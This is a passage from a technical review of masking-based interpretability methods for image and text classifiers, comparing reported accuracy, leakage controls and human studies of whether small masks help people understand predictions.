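| MNIST | Set to zero | 23.69% | −1.26 | 96.52% |
| MNIST | Random values | 0.65% | +0.36 | 99.11% |
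| MNIST | Shifted by up to 0.12 | 1.42% | +0.15 | 99.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifted by up to 0.12 | 12.99% | −1.96 | 90.43% |
| ImageNet | Shifted by up to 0.12 | 0.46% | −4.7 | 80.88% |
| Film reviews | Placeholder | 28.96% | −0.89 | 98.05% |
| Film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | −0.87 | 95.67% |
| Sentence pairs | Placeholder | 39% | −0.32 | 95.88% |
| Sentence pairs | Random words | 53.69% | −0.61 | 95.35% |

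The selection sizes look most impressive in the three rows with shifted pixels, but those tests don't hide any pixels. Instead, an algorithm searches for the small changes to unselected pixels that are most likely to alter the answer. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a white stroke shifted by 0.12 is still nearly white. A selection of 0.46% on ImageNet means that the answer usually stays the same when the other pixels change slightly. A viewer who saw only that 0.46% would have far less information than the network did.

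In the MNIST row with random values, all but about five pixels are replaced. Agreement above 99% is surprisingly high for so few pixels, and a code could produce it. The border of an MNIST image is black, so the network could assign a different set of five border pixels to each digit and select those. It could then identify the digit from the positions of the black pixels among the random greys. Bassan and colleagues report no test that would rule this out, and the design doesn't prevent it, because the same network selects the pixels and learns to classify the masked images.

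With unselected pixels replaced by zero, the network selected 23.69% of the image, although only about 19% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are nonzero. Selecting only the nonzero pixels would have left every image unchanged, giving perfect agreement with a smaller selection. The lower agreement in that row is therefore a result of how the network trained, not a limit of the task.

Bassan and colleagues also report that a larger size penalty produces smaller selections and lower agreement.

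### Noise masking

The most recent of these methods, from Formby, Wang and Smith's *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), returns to ordinary joint training on images. It trains a mask generator together with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and blends the masked regions with random noise. The classifier trains on masked and whole images at once, and a term in the objective makes its internal representations of the two similar. Another term pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Without it, a mask generator could satisfy a simple size penalty by dimming the whole image evenly.

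They tested the method on five datasets, three of them medical:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Masked images | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 67.04% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.22% | 68.02% | 96.9% |
| Lung CT | 71.95% | 71.22% | 99.0% |
| Brain MRI | 88.16% | 86.02% | 97.6% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.24% | 99.4% |

On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, the average mask value was about 50%, so roughly half of the image remained. The paper gives no average for the other datasets. The ultrasound result is less informative than it looks, because black background surrounds the scans and the generator could meet its target mostly by masking that background.

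On CIFAR-100, Formby and colleagues also trained a version without the term that makes the generator hide parts of the image. Its masks were almost completely white, and its accuracy on masked images was 74.9%, compared with 67.2% for the full method in the same experiment. Hiding part of the image therefore lowered accuracy by nearly eight points with everything else unchanged. The best CIFAR-100 pair of 2020 had a higher fidelity, 92.5%, with over 95% of the pixels hidden. Leakage in the 2020 pair could explain the higher fidelity, but so could a weaker comparison classifier.

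Like the 2020 pairs, this method has no protection against codes. The classifier trains on the generator's own masks, and the mask's shape is easy to see because smooth regions of photograph stand out against the patches of noise. The noise also carries a little information about the hidden part of the image, because its average brightness and contrast match those of the whole image. Formby and colleagues correctly say that the prediction can come "solely from the masked image", but that image includes the mask's shape. They did not test for leakage.

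They acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and suggest that it may shrink with larger datasets and higher resolution. Masking helped in one test, where they pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds: accuracy was 60.0% on masked images, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary classifier.

### Results side by side

No paper on a method with a leakage control reports all three of masked accuracy, an unmasked baseline and a hidden share for the same test. Empty cells in the table mark figures the papers do not report.

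| Method | Dataset | Accuracy with masking | Unmasked baseline | Hidden share | Leakage control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | MNIST | 93.8% (86.7% under EVAL-X) | 97.8% | | Predictor trains only on random masks |
| REAL-X | Chest X-rays | at least 73.0% | 78.0% | | Predictor trains only on random masks |
| REAL-X | Artificial data with a switch | 70.1% to 79.6% | | | Predictor trains only on random masks |
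| Hide&Seek | Credit defaults | AUROC 0.770 | | | Random replacement values |
| Hide&Seek | MNIST, 3s and 8s | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% | | Random replacement values |
| Merlin-Arthur | Census, sex hidden | 45% | | 92% | Adversarial selector |
| Sufficient subset training | MNIST, random values | | | 99.35% | None |
| Sufficient subset training | Film reviews, random words | | | 50.3% | None |
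| Noise masking | CIFAR-100 | 67.04% | 75.47% | | None |
| Noise masking | ImageNet | 68.02% | 70.22% | about 50% | None |
| Noise masking | Lung CT | 71.22% | 71.95% | | None |
| Noise masking | Brain MRI | 86.02% | 88.16% | | None |
| Noise masking | Abdominal ultrasound | 95.24% | 95.80% | | None |

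## Whether showing less makes a prediction easier to understand

According to premise 1 of the 2020 argument, the share of the input that is hidden measures interpretability, but Tagaris and Stafylopatis report no experiment in which people looked at the masks.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of measures for explanations, lists brevity among the most common stand-ins for interpretability, and adds that only an evaluation with people can measure interpretability itself. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a network to produce small masks for an existing classifier and call the masks "human-interpretable". Their objective rewards masks for being small, crisp and compact, properties that may or may not help a viewer.

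A mask can be short, its visible part can support the prediction, and a person can see why it does. Any of these can hold without the others:

| What the mask shows | Short? | Supports the answer? | Can a person see why? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel whose position signals the digit | Yes | No | No |
| "Terrible", from a remark about the reviewer's day | Yes | No | It seems so |
| A complete truck | No | Yes | Yes |
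| A watermark that appears on only one class | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they recognise it |
| Fifty scattered pixels in colours typical of the class | Yes | Partly | Probably not |

The hidden share measures only the first property. Tests for leakage address the second, and the third takes experiments with people.

### Fifty-one pixels of a photograph

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied masks like those in the last row. They call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

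They used no selector. Instead, they took finished classifiers and searched each CIFAR-10 image separately:

1. Give the classifier the whole image and note which class it predicts.
2. Hide each visible pixel in turn, and record how confident the classifier remains in that class.
3. Permanently hide the pixel whose loss does the least damage.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, then bring back the last 5% to go, which is 51 of 1,024.

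An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion runs of the network, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered least and hid 100 at a time until 10% remained.

The next table gives the accuracy of three networks on CIFAR-10. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on masked images for the two columns marked "retrained".

| Network | Whole images | 51 chosen pixels | 51 chosen pixels, retrained | 51 random pixels, retrained |
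| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy with 95% of each image hidden, and on average were slightly more confident than on whole images. For images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, it needed even fewer pixels, 22 to 26 on average, to stay that confident.

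Carter and colleagues then asked four volunteers to classify 100 of these images with 5%, 30% and 50% of the pixels visible. The networks had classified all 100 whole images correctly and confidently.

| Pixels visible | Hidden share | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 68.2% |

People classify about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. Carter and colleagues suggest that volunteers shown only 5% of an image's pixels beat chance by using colour, since blue pixels make an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

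The sample was only four people, and they had no practice with masked images. They also saw the sparsest version of each image first, so familiarity may have raised the later scores. But those scores are far below 94%, and the gap between 19% and the networks' 93% to 95% is too large to attribute to the sample.

These masks score very well on the 2020 measures, but people could read only about one in five of them. ResNet18 has a fidelity of 99.6% at a hidden share of 95%, which gives an FII of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the best 2020 run on CIFAR-10.

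Smaller sufficient subsets were also linked to mistakes and to lower accuracy on damaged images. For all three networks, the subsets were smaller on average when the network was wrong, so judging predictions by the share of pixels hidden would make the mistakes look better explained than the correct answers. When Carter and colleagues hid a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing, ResNet18 needed larger subsets to be confident. Its accuracy fell by one point on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

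### Real evidence that nobody can see

Overinterpretation and leakage can both produce a few pixels that look meaningless, but for different reasons. As an example of overinterpretation, suppose that 80% of the photographs with a certain shade of grey in the bottom left pixel show trucks, because trucks stand on asphalt. That pixel then justifies 80% confidence in "truck", however it was chosen, even though a viewer sees only a grey dot. With leakage, the pixel's value would support "truck" no better than "cat", and the confidence would come from which pixel the selector chose to show.

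An evaluator such as EVAL-X, which is trained on randomly masked inputs, could in principle tell these cases apart. It would correctly accept the grey pixel as evidence, but that would not help a viewer understand the prediction. So blocking leakage can make the visible pixels support the answer without making the mask easy to interpret.

Carter and colleagues believe that their subsets hold real evidence, because new networks trained on the subsets also classified them well. But Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining on chosen masks lets a network learn a code, and one of Carter's own checks suggests that something like this happened. They trained each type of network on pixels chosen with another type:

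| Pixels chosen with | Network trained on them | Accuracy on those pixels | That network's accuracy on whole images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

ResNet20 did better with 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18 than with the whole image. In the first four rows, accuracy almost exactly matches that of the network that chose the pixels, whichever network classified them. The likeliest explanation is that the choice of pixels carried the first network's answer. The search makes this possible, because it keeps whatever supports the class that the first network predicted. (Carter and colleagues take the same results as a sign that the evidence doesn't depend on the type of network.)

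The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. The top choice of Inception v3, a convolutional network, was correct 71.4% of the time when it was trained and tested on the chosen 10% of pixels, compared with 64.5% for a random 10%. But the correct class was among its top five choices more often with the random pixels, 85.4% to 83.7%. If the chosen pixels held more evidence about the picture, they should have raised both scores. They raised only the first, as we would expect if they mainly signal one particular answer.

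The random pixels are therefore better evidence for Carter's main point, since a random mask can't leak. With 51 random pixels, the retrained networks classified 50% to 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, five times the rate of guessing. The volunteers classified 40% correctly with six times as many pixels, even though a search had picked those pixels. The comparison is rough, because the networks had trained on thousands of masked images and the volunteers hadn't trained at all. Still, it suggests that scattered pixels hold much real information that people can't use.

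These figures also provide a baseline for the best CIFAR-10 run of 2020, which kept 96% of its accuracy with about 39 visible pixels. Random masks with 51 visible pixels give a fidelity of 54% to 57%, so the 2020 selector added about 40 points. We can't tell from this baseline how many of those points came from evidence and how many from leakage.

### How many words a reader needs

Text might suit short masks better, since a single word means more than a single pixel. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with film reviews in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built LimitedInk, a selector–predictor system that can select any given share of a text and favours unbroken phrases over isolated words.

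They took 100 reviews that the system had classified correctly and selected 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words in each. For comparison, they picked random words in the same amounts, again favouring unbroken phrases. Participants saw only the visible words, separated by gaps of random length to hide the review's length. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

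Shen and colleagues had 110 participants, out of 200 qualified workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They arranged the tasks so that nobody saw the same review twice, because a person who saw several selections from one review could have pieced it together.

With 10% of the words visible, people were right 61% of the time for the selected words and 63% for the random ones. The next table gives their F1 scores on the negative reviews:

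| Words visible | Selected words | Random words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When the system showed only 10% of the text, the smallest share tested, its choice of words did not help readers. It began to help at 20% and helped most at around 40%. Shen and colleagues point out that most earlier systems tested on these reviews selected only 10% to 30% of the text.

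The short selections were probably no worse than random words. Each condition had roughly 585 judgments, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between selected and random words (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels people guessed, not how often they guessed correctly.

They also suggest that the benefit of more words levels off at about 40%. The results on negative reviews fit that, but on positive reviews the score still rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%, the highest percentage they tested.

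Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one system and one kind of text. It also measures whether people can guess the answer from the visible words, which is not quite the same as whether they understand how the system reached it. But a reader who can't guess the answer from an explanation probably won't learn much else from it.

LimitedInk did best on the film reviews when it selected 50% of the text, scoring 0.90 on F1 against 0.91 for a classifier with the full text. Three earlier systems, which Shen and colleagues ran for comparison, scored between 0.79 and 0.84. On this task, a longer selection was better for the reader, with almost no loss in the classifier's F1.

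### What the radiologists judged

Two radiologists, who read chest X-rays for a living, ranked the masks for Jethani and colleagues. For each of the 50 X-rays, they saw the four methods' selections in random order and could declare ties. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, so a useful mask has to show the edges of both.

REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X's selections tended to follow the margins of the heart.

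The rest of the radiologists' ranking did not follow accuracy. They clearly preferred BASE-X to L2X, although L2X was slightly more accurate both with its own predictor and under EVAL-X. Both methods were close to chance under EVAL-X, so the preference can't reflect much difference in how well the visible regions supported the answer.

This is the best evidence so far that blocking leakage can also make masks more useful to people, but the evidence is limited. A rank of 1.08 means REAL-X's masks were better than the other three, but not necessarily good enough. The radiologists didn't make diagnoses from the masks, so nobody knows how often their diagnoses would have been right. REAL-X may also have shown more of the heart than the other methods, which would have given it an advantage.

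Experts may also favour masks that highlight what they were trained to look for. A mask around the heart looks sensible to a radiologist whether or not the predictor measures the heart's width.

### Fewer items, but which items?

Some studies find that people do better when shown less. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations made of concepts, which are named features of an image. The most common preference among participants was for fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with 8 or fewer.

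*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study of explanations for scheduling decisions. One group compared explanations of length two and three, and another compared lengths two and four. Both groups found the shorter explanation easier to understand, and the preference was stronger in the second group. However, these were participants' opinions, which can differ from how well people do with an explanation.

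These results don't contradict Carter's or Shen's. A person can name and think about each concept, so a shorter list of concepts leaves less to keep in mind. A single pixel is only a coloured dot, and hiding more pixels can make a picture harder to understand by breaking up the shapes that made it recognisable. Jethani and colleagues similarly note that smooth regions are generally easier to interpret than disconnected pixels.

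*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) builds explanations from larger units. It divides an image into nested shapes, labels each one by size and form (for instance, "small circle"), and estimates how much each shape contributed to the prediction. In the paper's user study, people preferred these explanations to those of standard methods. This result also concerns preference rather than understanding, and the method explains an existing classifier without hiding most of its input.

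A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the classifier will do. In a study described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), three groups learned about a classifier from example images and then predicted its decisions. One group saw explanations with the examples, one saw no explanations, and one saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the image, which were unrelated to the classifier. People who saw these maps were worse at predicting the decisions than people who saw no explanations. A mask that leaks might do similar harm, because it also directs attention to pixels that aren't the reason for the decision.

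Nobody appears to have run such a test on the 2020 masks, although it would be practical. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) collected 26,400 trials from 50 people asked to recognise objects, many of which were reduced to sparse fragments. An experiment of that size could compare masks that hide 96% of a CIFAR-10 image with random masks of the same size and with masks that hide less.

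### When an odd-looking mask is right

The best defence of short masks is that an accurate explanation will look silly if the classifier relies on something silly. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer. A mask showing only the ruler would look like a mistake, but the hospital could use it to find a serious flaw in its classifier.

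Their own ImageNet masks include similar cases. For a photograph of a giant panda, the pixels that were enough for 90% confidence included bamboo. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Masks steered towards the panda or the pizza would look more convincing but would conceal the problem. Tagaris and Stafylopatis also list detecting such problems as a use for their framework, and give the example of a watermark in the corner of one class's images.

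The defence works only if leakage has been ruled out. Suppose a jointly trained selector and predictor use the bottom left corner of every horse photograph, and many of those photographs have a watermark there. The predictor may have learned to associate the watermark with horses. Or the selector may detect the horse itself and show the corner as a code for "horse". In that case the watermark is a coincidence, and removing it from the dataset would not fix the problem.

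The two cases produce the same mask, but erasing the watermark and running the pair of networks again can distinguish them. If the mask still shows the corner and the prediction is still "horse", the watermark wasn't the evidence. The 2020 preprint reports no such check, so an odd mask from one of its pairs could reveal something about the data or just be a signal between the two networks.

Even without leakage, a mask shows which parts of the input were sufficient for the prediction, not which were necessary. For example, Inception v3 may recognise a panda from bamboo, but also recognise one in an empty concrete enclosure.

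The search can also create patterns that don't come from the network. On CIFAR-10, the pixels chosen for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the images. Carter and colleagues suspected that this happened because their procedure always broke ties between equally unimportant pixels in the same way. When they broke the ties at random, the cluster moved to the centre.
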